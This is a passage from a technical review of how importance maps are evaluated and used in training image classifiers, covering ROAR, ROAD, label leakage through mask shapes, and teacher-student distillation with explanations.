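Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign, which avoids the complication that signed rankings cause in ROAR. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that new networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. For simpler networks, DiffROAR was positive on photographs of house numbers, but the ranking was no better than random on pictures of clothing.

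Robust networks, trained on adversarial examples, did much better. Their DiffROAR scores were positive on all four datasets and grew with the size of the perturbations used in training. On images of house numbers, with 10% of the pixels kept, the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the ordinary one.

Nobody knows for certain which pixels matter in a photograph, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset where the answer is known. Each image consists of two blocks stacked in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other holds the same pattern of lines in every image. Networks classify these images with 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern block changes almost none of their predictions, so they rely on the digit. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlight both blocks, while those of robust networks highlight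 only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient for one image also marks places where other images have their digits. They call this feature leakage (a confusing term here, since no label leaks). To test it, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. The gradients of ordinary networks then marked the digit and not the empty block.

They also proved a version of this for a simplified dataset. An input has $d$ blocks, and one block $j$, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal:

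$$x = (\eta g_1,\ \ldots,\ y u^* + \eta g_j,\ \ldots,\ \eta g_d)$$

Here $y$ is the label (+1 or −1), $u^*$ is a fixed pattern and the $g$ terms are noise, with $\eta$ below $1/(10d)$. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient has exactly the same size in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. Its gradient therefore separates blocks that sometimes matter from blocks that never do, but does not show which block matters in a given image.

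The gradient is right in a sense, because the network would respond to a digit drawn in the empty block. But it is a poor guide for a new model, because reweighting by an ordinary network's gradients would leave the digit and the distracting pattern about equally visible. A robust network's map would mark only the digit, but a map that marks only the strokes of a 0 is itself a picture of a 0, so the new model could classify it without any pixels from the image.

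### Fifty-one pixels are enough

The most extreme retraining results come from Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They repeatedly deleted the pixel whose removal least reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence, until only 5% remained, about 51 of the 1,024 pixels. The result looks like a few coloured dots on a blank background. Four participants classified such images with 19.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people shown complete images. Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on these reduced images and evaluated them on test images reduced in the same way.

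| Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for one trained on complete images. The selected pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they followed the plate and the table behind it, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

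Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. They argue that the selected pixels are genuine statistical patterns of the dataset, since a network trained on them generalises to test images. They selected the pixels using the first network's predicted class, not the true label, so no test labels leaked into the images. Pixels selected by one architecture also worked for training another in all six combinations they tried.

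The new networks may instead have learned to infer the first network's predictions from the positions of the selected pixels, which would also explain much of this. The first network has already classified the image, and its answer determines which pixels survive. There are far more ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024 than there are classes, so the positions alone could encode that answer. The new networks' accuracy is almost the same as the first network's, as expected if they were recovering its predictions. On corrupted test images, where the accuracy of a ResNet20 trained on full images drops to 69.4%, the network trained on dots is again close, at 70.6%.

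Another result gives some support to the same explanation. A ResNet18 classified the pixels it had selected with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, identical except for its random starting weights, reached only 25.8% on the same pixels. If the colours of those pixels were strong evidence in general, the second network might have done better. The result is not conclusive, because neither network had trained on mostly blank images, and such networks do no better than chance on random dots. The table's comparison with random pixels is also inconclusive, because random positions encode nothing. Training a network on the positions without the colours would distinguish between the two explanations.

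### What the shape of a mask gives away

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) ran that kind of test in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, with masks from eight map-making methods. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, as black-and-white images without the photographs' pixel values. It reached nearly 80% accuracy with the best masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. The best masks came from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, so the masks' outlines probably explain much of SmoothGrad's strangely high scores in the ROAR experiments.

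Their analysis splits up the mutual information between the retrained network's input and the class. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after deleting pixels and filling the holes. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the information in the visible pixel values once the mask is known, which is what a retraining test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the filled image. If the filling is a constant colour, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the filled image, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full. Rong and colleagues confirmed that a small network can identify which pixels were filled with a constant almost without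 error.

In their example, an object is on the left or right of the picture, and the class is its side. A perfect map marks the object. Deleting the marked pixels leaves only background, so the pixel values contain no information about the class, but the position of the hole still reveals it. If both sides are equally likely, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits. The retrained network makes no mistakes, so ROAR gives the perfect map the worst possible score.

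The explainer computes such an outline from the image, so by the information argument in the previous section, the outline cannot contain more information about the class than the image does. Using it is not cheating in itself, but it is a mistake to attribute the outline's information to the visible pixels. A network that has learned to rely on outlines fails on plain images, which have none. Soft maps probably leak information too, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so a sudden change after reweighting often comes from the map.

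Studies of input masking found related effects in networks that had not been retrained. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs. Removing random patches lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy faster than removing the most important ones first, because scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, which are both ImageNet classes. They also showed that a mask's shape can reveal the class of the hidden object, and argued that training on randomly masked images is not enough to stop a network from using that shape.

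The risk is greater when the map-maker can benefit from sending a message. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train two networks together, a selector that chooses pixels and a predictor that classifies the image from them. One such method, L2X, multiplies the image by the selector's mask, just as reweighting does, and trains both networks to maximise

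$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x \odot s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the mask and $q$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the true class $y$. When they allowed the selector a single pixel from each handwritten digit, the predictor's accuracy was 96%. No single pixel of a digit can be that informative. The selector had classified the digit itself and signalled the answer by its choice of position, for which ten positions are enough.

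Jethani and colleagues proved that the training objective rewards this. If the image fully determines the class, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and the method penalises the number of selected pixels, then the best solution never selects more than one pixel. They also proved that the selector will leave out features that only determine which other features are relevant. In their medical example, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. The selector can use the blood test to choose which scan to show the predictor, without ever marking the blood test as important.

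### Masks made from the right answer

In all of these cases the explainer had to work out the class from the image, but Lee and Chang (2021), in *Attribution Mask*, supplied the true label $t$. Their method uses a trained teacher network to compute the gradient of the score for class $t$, multiplies it by the sign of each pixel, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the image by this soft mask and repeats the procedure on the masked image, sometimes ten or more times. They masked every CIFAR-10 training and test image this way.

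The teacher's accuracy rose from 91.5% to 99.8% when it was tested on masked images, without further training. New networks trained on the masked images did about as well. Their main reported range is 99.7% to 100%, though the full results include accuracies as low as 99.1%. A wide residual network reached 100%, compared with 95.1% on ordinary images. Lee and Chang interpret this as evidence that the masks filter out irrelevant parts of each image and leave features that any network can easily use.

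The weakest teacher's results make it hard to accept that the students learn from the teacher's knowledge of what dogs or ships look like. This seven-layer network misclassified one test image in six, yet every student reached at least 99.7% accuracy using its masks. The teacher's knowledge cannot explain the students' accuracy on the images it misclassified. The procedure was given the correct label for each image and computed the mask from the gradient of that class.

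These results don't show generalisation, because preparing a test image this way requires knowing its label. With a new photograph, a user would have to guess the class first. If the guess came from the teacher, the student would probably repeat the teacher's mistakes, and its accuracy would fall to about 91.5%.

One could test how much the students learned about images by taking test photographs of cats, applying masks computed for the class "dog", and giving the masked photographs to a student. The student should still answer "cat" if it learned to recognise clearer pictures of cats, but will answer "dog" if it gets the label from the mask. A stricter test would assign every test image a random label and compute its mask for that label. If the students still predicted these labels nearly 100% of the time, the content of the photographs would be almost irrelevant to their score.

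### Making leakage harder

Rong and colleagues address the problem by making the deleted pixels hard to detect. Their method, noisy linear imputation, replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of $1/6$ for the four direct neighbours and $1/12$ for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values become unknowns in a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly because each equation involves only nine pixels. They also add a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled areas by their smoothness.

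When the deleted pixels were filled with a constant, deleting the most important pixels first and deleting the least important first produced unrelated rankings of the eight methods (rank correlation −0.01). SmoothGrad on integrated gradients ranked best in one order and worst in the other. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar (0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders), so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. The resulting test, ROAD (remove and debias), takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

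The remedy is partial because the filled areas are harder to detect but still detectable. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map improves its ROAD score as reliably as its ROAR score, in 78 of 81 comparisons, so the preference for compact holes remains.

Both tests are still used. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supports a new map-making method with ROAR on CIFAR-10 and ROAD on ImageNet. They chose ROAD because mask shapes can leak information, but they describe running it with a "fixed imputer". If that means filling the holes with a constant, it removes the part of ROAD meant to prevent the leak.

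Jethani and colleagues change how the evaluating network is trained instead of changing the images it evaluates. Their test, EVAL-X, trains a network on images in which a coin flip decides whether each pixel stays, and then uses this network to evaluate the explainer's selections. Random masks contain no information about an image's class, so the network doesn't learn to infer the class from the mask, whereas a network retrained on the explainer's own masks, as in ROAR, can. However, coin flips keep close to half the pixels of every image, so the network has to extrapolate when it classifies a digit reduced to a single pixel.

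Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking applies the mask inside a network that is already trained. At every layer, it fills a thin border around the visible region with averages of neighbouring values and discards the other masked values, so that the network does not detect the mask's edge as an edge in the image. With this method, a ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet when half of each photograph was removed. Layer masking could in principle also be used to train a new model, but it was designed for masks of 0 and 1 and would need changes for soft maps.

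### Could LeaSE's maps contain memorised labels?

LeaSE makes its maps from the explainer's own predictions, so they can't leak labels directly, as the maps in *Attribution Mask* do. They can still leak labels that the explainer has memorised from its training images, because the audience trains on the same images.

Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "dog". An explainer that has memorised this label will make a map for "dog". The audience trains on the reweighted image with the same label, and may learn to associate maps of this kind with "dog". The same effect occurs with correctly labelled images, but it is harder to notice because the explainer gives the same answer whether it memorised the label or recognised the animal. This makes the training task easier than it should be, and the audience learns less about cats and dogs.

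Hosseini and Xie do not test for this, and it may not happen. Whether it does depends on how much the explainer memorises during the search. The maps may also be too noisy to carry information, since a one-step map gets closer to its random starting values as the explainer becomes more confident.

Leakage could not directly inflate the published LeaSE results, because the final network trains and is tested on plain images. It would instead harm the search. LeaSE's equations validate the audience on images without maps, where a learned code is useless, so the audience's validation loss would be a poor guide to the explainer's architecture. That loss also pushes the search away from architectures whose maps encourage such codes, though perhaps only weakly, because the signal is multiplied by so many small step sizes.

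SANAS is more exposed to this problem because it reweights test images too. Its second set of weights could learn to copy the first set's predictions, which are right more often on memorised training images than on new ones. Giving the second set the image and the map side by side should make any prediction encoded in the map especially easy to read. In Hosseini and Xie's ablation, this worked less well than multiplying the two. Over-reliance on the map could explain that result, but so could the map being less useful in this form.

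Random labels would allow a direct test. One could assign random labels to 5,000 of the 25,000 training images, train the explainer on all 25,000, and compute its maps. A separate "reader" network would then train on the maps alone, with the maps of 1,000 randomly labelled images held out for testing. The labels of these 1,000 images have no connection with the pictures, so the reader can beat 10% accuracy only if the explainer memorised the labels and its maps encode them. Chance alone would move the result by about one percentage point. As a control, one could train a second explainer without those 1,000 images and train a new reader on its maps. That reader should score about 10% on the same 1,000 images.

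If the reader beat chance, the remedy would be to divide the training images into two halves and train an explainer on each. Each explainer would make maps only for the half it had not seen, so no map could contain a memorised label for its own image. For a fair comparison, a second search would use the same two explainers, but each would make maps for the half it had trained on. Any difference in final test error between the two searches would then come from whether the explainers had already trained on the images they mapped.

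## Do students generalise better when a teacher's maps guide them?

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching with Commentaries*, ran an experiment close to LeaSE and included the shuffled-map control that LeaSE lacks. They trained one network to choose a point in each image. They then multiplied the image's pixels by a round, soft-edged mask of fixed width, brightest at that point, and gave the student the result in both training and testing.

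The mask-making network, with weights $\phi$, learns from the student's validation loss $L_V$. If the student's weights $\hat\theta$ minimise its training loss $L_T$, the effect of the masks on those weights is

$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial\phi} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 L_T}{\partial\theta\,\partial\theta^\top}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L_T}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi^\top}$$

Inverting the matrix takes too much computation for a large network, so Raghu and colleagues approximate the inverse with the first term of a series. That term is a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes the method nearly the same as the single gradient step in LeaSE.

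They then froze the mask-making network and trained three new ResNet-18 students with its masks. One control placed the masks at random, and another gave each image a different image's mask. The unmasked figures come from another experiment in the same paper, which used the same type of student and similar training settings.

| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 93.84 | 74.79 |
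| Learned mask | 92.99 | 73.16 |
| Mask at a random position | 92.15 | 71.27 |
| Learned mask of another image | 91.69 | 71.50 |

The position of the mask matters, since students with the learned masks scored 0.8 and 1.7 points higher than those with the better control. But students without any mask scored higher still, by about the same margins. Raghu and colleagues did not expect masks to raise accuracy on standard problems, because the background may contain information about the class.

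Masks did help when the background was misleading. Raghu and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in a set of bird photographs so that each species always appeared in front of the same type of scene. The masks raised accuracy from 25.8% to 30.5% on test images that paired species and scenes differently, but lowered it from 78.8% to 74.7% on validation images with the original pairing. The masks were also much stronger here than on CIFAR. With a centred mask that peaks at 1, the corners of a CIFAR image keep about a third of their brightness, while the corners of a bird photograph keep less than 1%. Raghu and colleagues did not test shuffled masks on the bird photographs, and a fixed mask in the centre of every image might have done nearly as well, since photographers tend to put the bird in the middle.

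### Maps as targets

Most other teacher-student experiments use the map in the loss, and the student classifies plain images at test time. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a loss that pulls the student's map towards the teacher's, and they varied the number of training images. Their teacher was a ResNet-34 trained on all of ImageNet, with 73.3% accuracy, and their student was a ResNet-18.

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 50 images per class | 200 images per class | All images |
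|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 23.3 | 47.0 | 69.8 |
| Labels and the teacher's attention maps | 38.3 | 54.7 | 69.7 |
| Teacher's predictions | 49.8 | 63.1 | 71.8 |
| Teacher's predictions and Grad-CAM maps | 54.9 | 64.1 | 71.8 |

The second row uses the attention-transfer method of Zagoruyko and Komodakis. With or without the teacher's predictions, the maps help a great deal when images are scarce but not at all when the student has the full dataset the teacher trained on. This fits the theory that explanations reduce the amount of data needed.

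The gain also depends on what else the student learns from. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues added Grad-CAM maps to CRD, a different distillation method, accuracy rose by 4.7, 3.1 and 1.1 points for the three amounts of data, the last being the full dataset. They did not try maps from the wrong images, so some of the gain could come from regularisation by the extra loss term rather than from what the maps show.

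Other groups have also trained students with the help of a teacher's explanations. Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation*, used explanations that score groups of features instead of single ones, and report substantially better students than ordinary distillation produces. *IMPACTX* (2025) also constrains training with a teacher's explanations. In *AutoFocus-IL* (2025), the teacher is a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, and the student is a robot controller that learns by copying an expert's actions. The loss is

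$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \lambda\,\big\lVert (1-g_t)\odot\psi^2(o_t)\big\rVert_2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{BC}$ measures the difference from the expert's actions, $g_t$ is the teacher's map of the camera image $o_t$, and $\psi$ is the student's internal feature map. The second term penalises activity outside the regions that the teacher marked. A general vision-language model has seen far more than a few robot demonstrations, so this is a setting where the ImageNet results would predict a benefit. The controller needs no maps once it is trained.

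### Imitating the teacher and being right

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, used student models to measure the quality of explanations of text classifiers. The teacher, a BERT language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.5% accuracy. The students learned from the teacher's predictions, never the true labels, and from the 10% of words that an explanation method ranked highest. At test time they received only the review. A student's score was the percentage of new reviews for which its prediction matched the teacher's.

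Either a penalty pulled the student's attention towards the words that the teacher's explanation highlighted, or the student had to predict which words those were. One control highlighted random words. Another deliberately encoded the label by highlighting the first tenth of the review if the verdict was positive and the second tenth if it was negative.

| Agreement with the teacher (%) | BERT student, attention penalty, 2,000 reviews | LSTM student, word prediction, 4,000 reviews |
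|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| Random words | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| Code for the label | 88.3 | 77.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 78.8 |
| Teacher's attention | 95.2 | 78.1 |

For the BERT student, the controls work as intended. Random words leave agreement unchanged, the label code lowers it, and the teacher's attention raises it by 2.6 points. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that label codes cannot inflate scores on their test, because the student gets no explanations at test time.

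This is less clear for the LSTM student, an older and smaller type of network. The teacher's attention raised its score by 7.0 points, but random words raised it by 4.7 and the code by 6.3. Pruthi and colleagues mark neither control's gain as statistically significant, although they mark a smaller gain from another explanation method. Predicting the code means predicting the verdict a second time, which could help a weak student early in training. With 8,000 reviews, the gains were 1.3 points from random words and 3.2 from the teacher's attention. Without such controls, researchers would credit the whole gain to the explanations.

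As on ImageNet, the benefit shrank with more data. On questions about a passage, the teacher's explanations raised the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 training examples, by 2.9 points with 4,000, and not at all with 16,000.

A rise in agreement with the teacher from 92.6% to 95.2% doesn't necessarily mean a rise in accuracy. A student that always agreed with this teacher would repeat all of its mistakes and be right 93.5% of the time. A student that agrees on 95.2% of reviews could have an accuracy anywhere from 88.7% to 98.3%, depending on whether they disagree when the teacher is right or when it is wrong. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, a student that imitates it better will probably rely on the shortcut more.

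Pruthi and colleagues repeated the test with 30 people as students. Most people can already tell a good review from a bad one, so they could have matched the teacher without understanding it. To prevent this, the researchers used a set of reviews half of which the teacher had misjudged, so a person who judged every review correctly would have scored only 50%. The participants scored 75% after seeing random words, 69% after the teacher's attention and 68% after explanations from another method, LIME. With ten people in each group, none of the differences was significant. *Learning to Scaffold* later turned the same idea into a training objective for the explanations themselves.

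### A few human annotations and many maps

A teacher's maps are more likely to make a student right if the teacher has learned where to look from people. Crum, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching AI to Teach*, tested this on the detection of computer-generated faces. They had 1,821 images on which people had marked the regions that helped them to tell real faces from fake ones. They trained ten teachers on these images, kept the one with the best validation result, and used it to make maps for a set of images six times as large, which nobody had annotated. The students trained on the larger set with the loss

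$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\lVert s_T - s_S\rVert^2 - \alpha\log p(y)$$

where $s_T$ and $s_S$ are the teacher's and student's maps and $p(y)$ is the student's probability for the true class. The teachers learned from the human markings with the same loss, with $\alpha = 0.5$.

The test images had no maps applied. They included 600,000 fakes from six generators, only one of which had supplied training images. The results below are areas under the curve (AUC), averaged over ten students. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real face, so guessing gives 0.5.

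| Training | DenseNet | ResNet | Xception | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small set, human maps | 0.633 | 0.612 | 0.730 | 0.679 |
| Large set, no maps | 0.629 | 0.555 | 0.586 | 0.610 |
| Large set, maps from a teacher trained on labels alone | 0.591 | 0.601 | 0.694 | 0.645 |
| Large set, maps from a teacher trained with human maps | 0.696 | 0.634 | 0.722 | 0.617 |
| Large set, best teacher and settings | 0.767 | 0.718 | 0.743 | 0.746 |

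More images alone did not help. The larger set came from the same sources as the small one, so it probably contained more examples of the same artefacts. All four architectures did better with the best teacher's maps than with either baseline, and the gain for DenseNet was 0.13. For Xception, the gain over the small set with human maps was only 0.01.

The scores in the last row are somewhat optimistic, because Crum and colleagues chose the best teacher, an Xception network, by its students' scores on the same test set they used to report results. They also lowered $\alpha$ to 0.01, which gave copying the map 99% of the weight in the loss. (Training with Explanations Alone, a later method, drops the label loss.) Choosing the teacher this way cannot explain all of the improvement, because the fourth row also beats training without maps on every architecture, though only barely for Inception.

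Crum and colleagues passed the worst teacher's maps to students of other architectures, though they did not test shuffled maps. These students had AUCs of 0.56 for DenseNet, 0.56 for ResNet and 0.49 for Xception, compared with 0.71, 0.66 and 0.72 with the best teacher's maps, so the content of the maps made a large difference. The worst teacher was an Inception network whose maps missed the important parts of the face, even though it had the best validation result in its group of ten. A teacher's accuracy on familiar images was therefore a poor guide to the quality of its maps.

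It is less clear how much of the gain came from the human annotations. Even when teachers were trained on labels alone, their students outperformed models trained without maps on three of the four architectures. Crum and colleagues also ran the experiment on fake irises, such as printed photographs and patterned contact lenses. Maps from label-trained teachers raised the AUC by between 0.003 and 0.034 over training without maps. Adding human annotations to the teachers' training changed it by a further −0.002 to 0.008, which is within the variation between runs. On irises, at least, most of the benefit came from the maps or the extra loss term, and little came from the human annotations.

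Researchers at the same university have continued this line of work with human maps. *Divisive Decisions* (Piland, 2025) trains a network using its maps for both the right and the wrong class, which should differ in the regions that people marked. This method generalised better than training with only the right-class map on fake faces, fake biometric samples and chest X-rays.

### A network that learns from its own maps

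If there is no separate teacher, the maps cannot bring in knowledge from other data. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2020), in *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation*, nevertheless found a small gain. Their method never applies a map to the pixels. For each training image, it computes one Grad-CAM map per class and compares the maps with each other. If the map $e^k$ for class $k$ resembles the map $e^c$ for the true class $c$, class $k$ gets a larger share of the target probability:

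$$q^k = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\cos(e^k, e^c)+1}{\sum_{m\neq c}\big(\cos(e^m,e^c)+1\big)}$$

The target for the true class is always $\alpha = 0.9$. Suppose that on a picture of a cat, the "dog" map has a similarity of 0.8 to the "cat" map, and the other eight maps have a similarity of 0. The target for "dog" is then 0.018, and the target for each of the other eight classes is 0.010. The network trains on ordinary labels first because its early maps are almost random. At test time, it classifies plain images.

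On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of a 14-layer ResNet from 90.26% to 91.21%, about the same as the 91.14% it reached by distillation from a larger teacher. Gu and colleagues then shuffled the target probabilities among the wrong classes, which destroys the information from the maps. Accuracy was still 90.91%, so about two thirds of the gain did not depend on the maps. For an 8-layer ResNet, about a third of the gain remained after shuffling. When the maps were simple gradients instead of Grad-CAM, around 85% remained in both networks. Much of the benefit seems to come from discouraging overconfident predictions, and the maps add between 0.05 and 0.5 percentage points.

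### Hiding what the teacher found important

Hiding is based on the opposite assumption, that the student should learn to do without the evidence the teacher relies on most. *Learning to Mask* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2022) applied it to face forgeries. The method finds the 25% of locations where the teacher's attention map is highest and deletes them from the student's internal features, not from the pixels. The student classifies the image from what remains. Fei and colleagues do not state whether the deletion continues at test time.

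They compared this with deleting the 25% with the lowest attention, which amounts to highlighting, and with deleting a random 25%. FF++ and WDF are collections of forged videos. In their columns, the training and test images came from the same collection. In the last column, the student trained on one type of forgery from FF++ and was tested on images from CelebDF, which it had not trained on.

| AUC (%) | FF++ | WDF | CelebDF (unseen) |
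|---|---|---|---|
| Hide high attention | 98.59 | 86.70 | 81.41 |
| Hide low attention | 99.10 | 87.32 | 77.48 |
| Hide at random | 99.04 | 87.44 | 80.95 |

Students did best on unseen forgeries when the features the teacher's maps rated most important were hidden, and worst when those features were highlighted. On familiar forgeries, the order was reversed for FF++ and nearly reversed for WDF. This is the most direct comparison of highlighting and hiding, because only the choice of locations changed.

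The advantage over random hiding is only 0.46 points, and Fei and colleagues report no variation between runs, so it could be noise. Highlighting scored 3.5 points below random hiding, which is better evidence of a real difference. The student seems to generalise badly when it always has the features the teacher's maps rank highest, and hiding a random quarter of the features may work nearly as well as hiding the top quarter. It is unknown how much hiding gains over no hiding. Fei and colleagues quote an AUC of 65.3% for a standard Xception detector on CelebDF, but that figure comes from another paper and a different training set. Their own detector also blends the features of pairs of images during training, which added 1.4 points.

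Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Sufficient Learn?*, hide the regions that a model's own maps mark, so the model is its own teacher. For each training image, their method finds the most likely wrong class, $c$, and looks for a small set of regions $S$ whose removal would change the prediction from the true class $y$ to $c$. It adds one region at a time, choosing the one that most increases

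$$\lambda_1\big[f_c(I\setminus S) + 1 - f_c(S)\big] + \lambda_2\big[1 - f_y(I\setminus S) + f_y(S)\big]$$

Here $f_c(I\setminus S)$ is the model's confidence in class $c$ given the image $I$ without those regions, and $f_c(S)$ is its confidence given only those regions. The method then keeps the original label and fills the regions with background from another photograph, because a black patch could become a new shortcut. The model trains on both unaltered and altered images and is tested on unaltered ones.

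Chen and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the regions. They built on LIMA, a search method that looks for regions that support a model's prediction. Using 100 ImageNet classes, they trained a classifier on top of CLIP, a large pretrained image model that they left unchanged. They tested the classifier on ordinary photographs, artworks and other renditions, and sketches.

| Accuracy (%), regions chosen by | Photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
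|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 89.50 | 60.94 | 57.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.04 | 61.21 | 57.98 |
| LIMA | 90.41 | 61.55 | 58.32 |
| Grad-CAM, aimed at the wrong class | 89.14 | 60.90 | 56.89 |
| LIMA, aimed at the wrong class (their method) | 91.14 | 62.59 | 59.07 |

Their method gained about 1.5 points on each test. The gains were usually smaller when they trained whole networks (0.4 to 1.9 points), and smaller again with all 1,000 ImageNet classes (0.3 to 0.6). They ran no control with random regions, which is a serious gap given how well random hiding did on face forgeries. The fourth row partly fills this gap. Pasting background over badly chosen regions made the model slightly worse, so altering the images does not help by itself.

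The best way to fill the regions remains unsettled. In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues write that backgrounds from other images can distort a picture's meaning, and they use blurred, averaged or low-frequency content instead.

### Why highlighting helps in some cases and hiding in others

Crum and colleagues and Fei and colleagues both trained detectors of fake faces and tested them on fakes from unfamiliar sources. One group improved its results by highlighting the regions that the teacher's maps marked as important, while the other did so by hiding them. A simple example shows how both methods could work. Suppose a detector can use either a blending artefact or a mismatch in the lighting. Using the artefact, it correctly classifies 99% of faces from the program that made the training images and 60% of faces from other programs. Using the lighting, it correctly classifies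 90% and 85%, respectively.

| What the teacher relies on | Student's cue | Familiar fakes (%) | Unfamiliar fakes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | Highlighted: artefact | 99 | 60 |
| Artefact | Hidden: lighting | 90 | 85 |
| Lighting | Highlighted: lighting | 90 | 85 |
| Lighting | Hidden: artefact | 99 | 60 |

A teacher trained on labels from one forgery program will tend to rely on the artefact, so hiding the areas its map marks as most important helps the student on new programs. A teacher that has learned from people's markings may rely on the lighting, and then highlighting those areas helps. Highlighting is therefore a good choice if the teacher has knowledge that the student's training images don't provide, whether from people or from a much larger dataset, while hiding is better if the teacher has learned from the same narrow data as the student.

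It is hard to know which case applies, because validation images from the same source as the training images always favour models that rely on the artefact. This happened in three of the experiments. Fei and colleagues would have rejected the masking that worked best on unseen forgeries if they had judged it by their tests on familiar ones. Raghu and colleagues' bird masks lowered validation accuracy by 4 points but raised accuracy on the changed backgrounds by almost 5. In Crum and colleagues' experiment, the Inception teacher selected on validation images turned out to produce the worst maps. Choosing between highlighting and hiding therefore requires either a few labelled images from the new source or outside knowledge of which evidence will still be reliable there.

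Chen and colleagues' method improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which the example does not predict. This is probably because their model also trains on the plain images, so it can keep the strong cue and learn the weaker one as a backup. By contrast, Fei and colleagues' student never trains with the features its teacher relies on most.

The example also leaves out benefits that do not depend on the maps' content. Random hiding, random words and shuffled targets each produced good results in at least one experiment, and label-trained teachers helped most of Crum and colleagues' students even though those teachers had no human guidance about where to look. One could separate these effects by training label-only and human-guided teachers on the same fake faces, then training students of each teacher with highlighting, hiding, random hiding or no maps. If the benefit comes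 from the teacher's knowledge, the human-guided teacher's students should do best on unfamiliar generators with highlighting, and the label-only teacher's students should do best with hiding. If random hiding works as well as the better of highlighting and hiding for both teachers, the maps are unnecessary.

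## Do importance maps remove shortcuts or pass them on?

An importance map would probably remove a shortcut only if the person or model that made the map does not use that shortcut. Suppose that in a set of training images of clothes, a coloured square in the corner nearly always matches the type of garment. A person marking the relevant pixels would outline the garment, and a teacher trained on images without the squares would probably mark the garment too. Multiplying the images by either map would dim the square. But a teacher trained on images with the squares would probably rely on the square, so a faithful map would mark it. Multiplying the images by that map would make the square brighter relative to the garment.

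Most experiments use maps that people drew or that come from known object positions, and a few use maps from a teacher that does not rely on the shortcut. Experiments rarely use maps from a model that has learned the shortcut, but LeaSE does, since its explainer and audience train on the same images.

### Clothes on photographic backgrounds

In the newest controlled test, Dembinsky and colleagues pasted small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags onto photographs from CIFAR-10. They planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. In the main test images it matched in only 10%, which is chance with ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

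Every model trained on the ordinary images with an extra objective based on the object's true outline. Two of the four objectives used altered images. "Sufficiency" trained the model to give the right label when shown only the object, and "uncertainty" trained it to give all classes equal probability when the object was covered. The other two constrained the model's own gradient map. "Invariance" penalised importance outside the outline, and "alignment" rewarded maps that resembled the outline.

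Sufficiency raised average accuracy more than the map constraints did, but its gain depended heavily on the shortcut and was clearest for the squares and for backgrounds that matched 95% of the time. Tints were harder to remove, because the object keeps its tint when it is cut out. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues expect a similar problem for MaskTune when a camera or scanner slightly changes every pixel. Without a planted shortcut, none of the objectives helped noticeably. The vision transformer showed the same pattern with less room for improvement.

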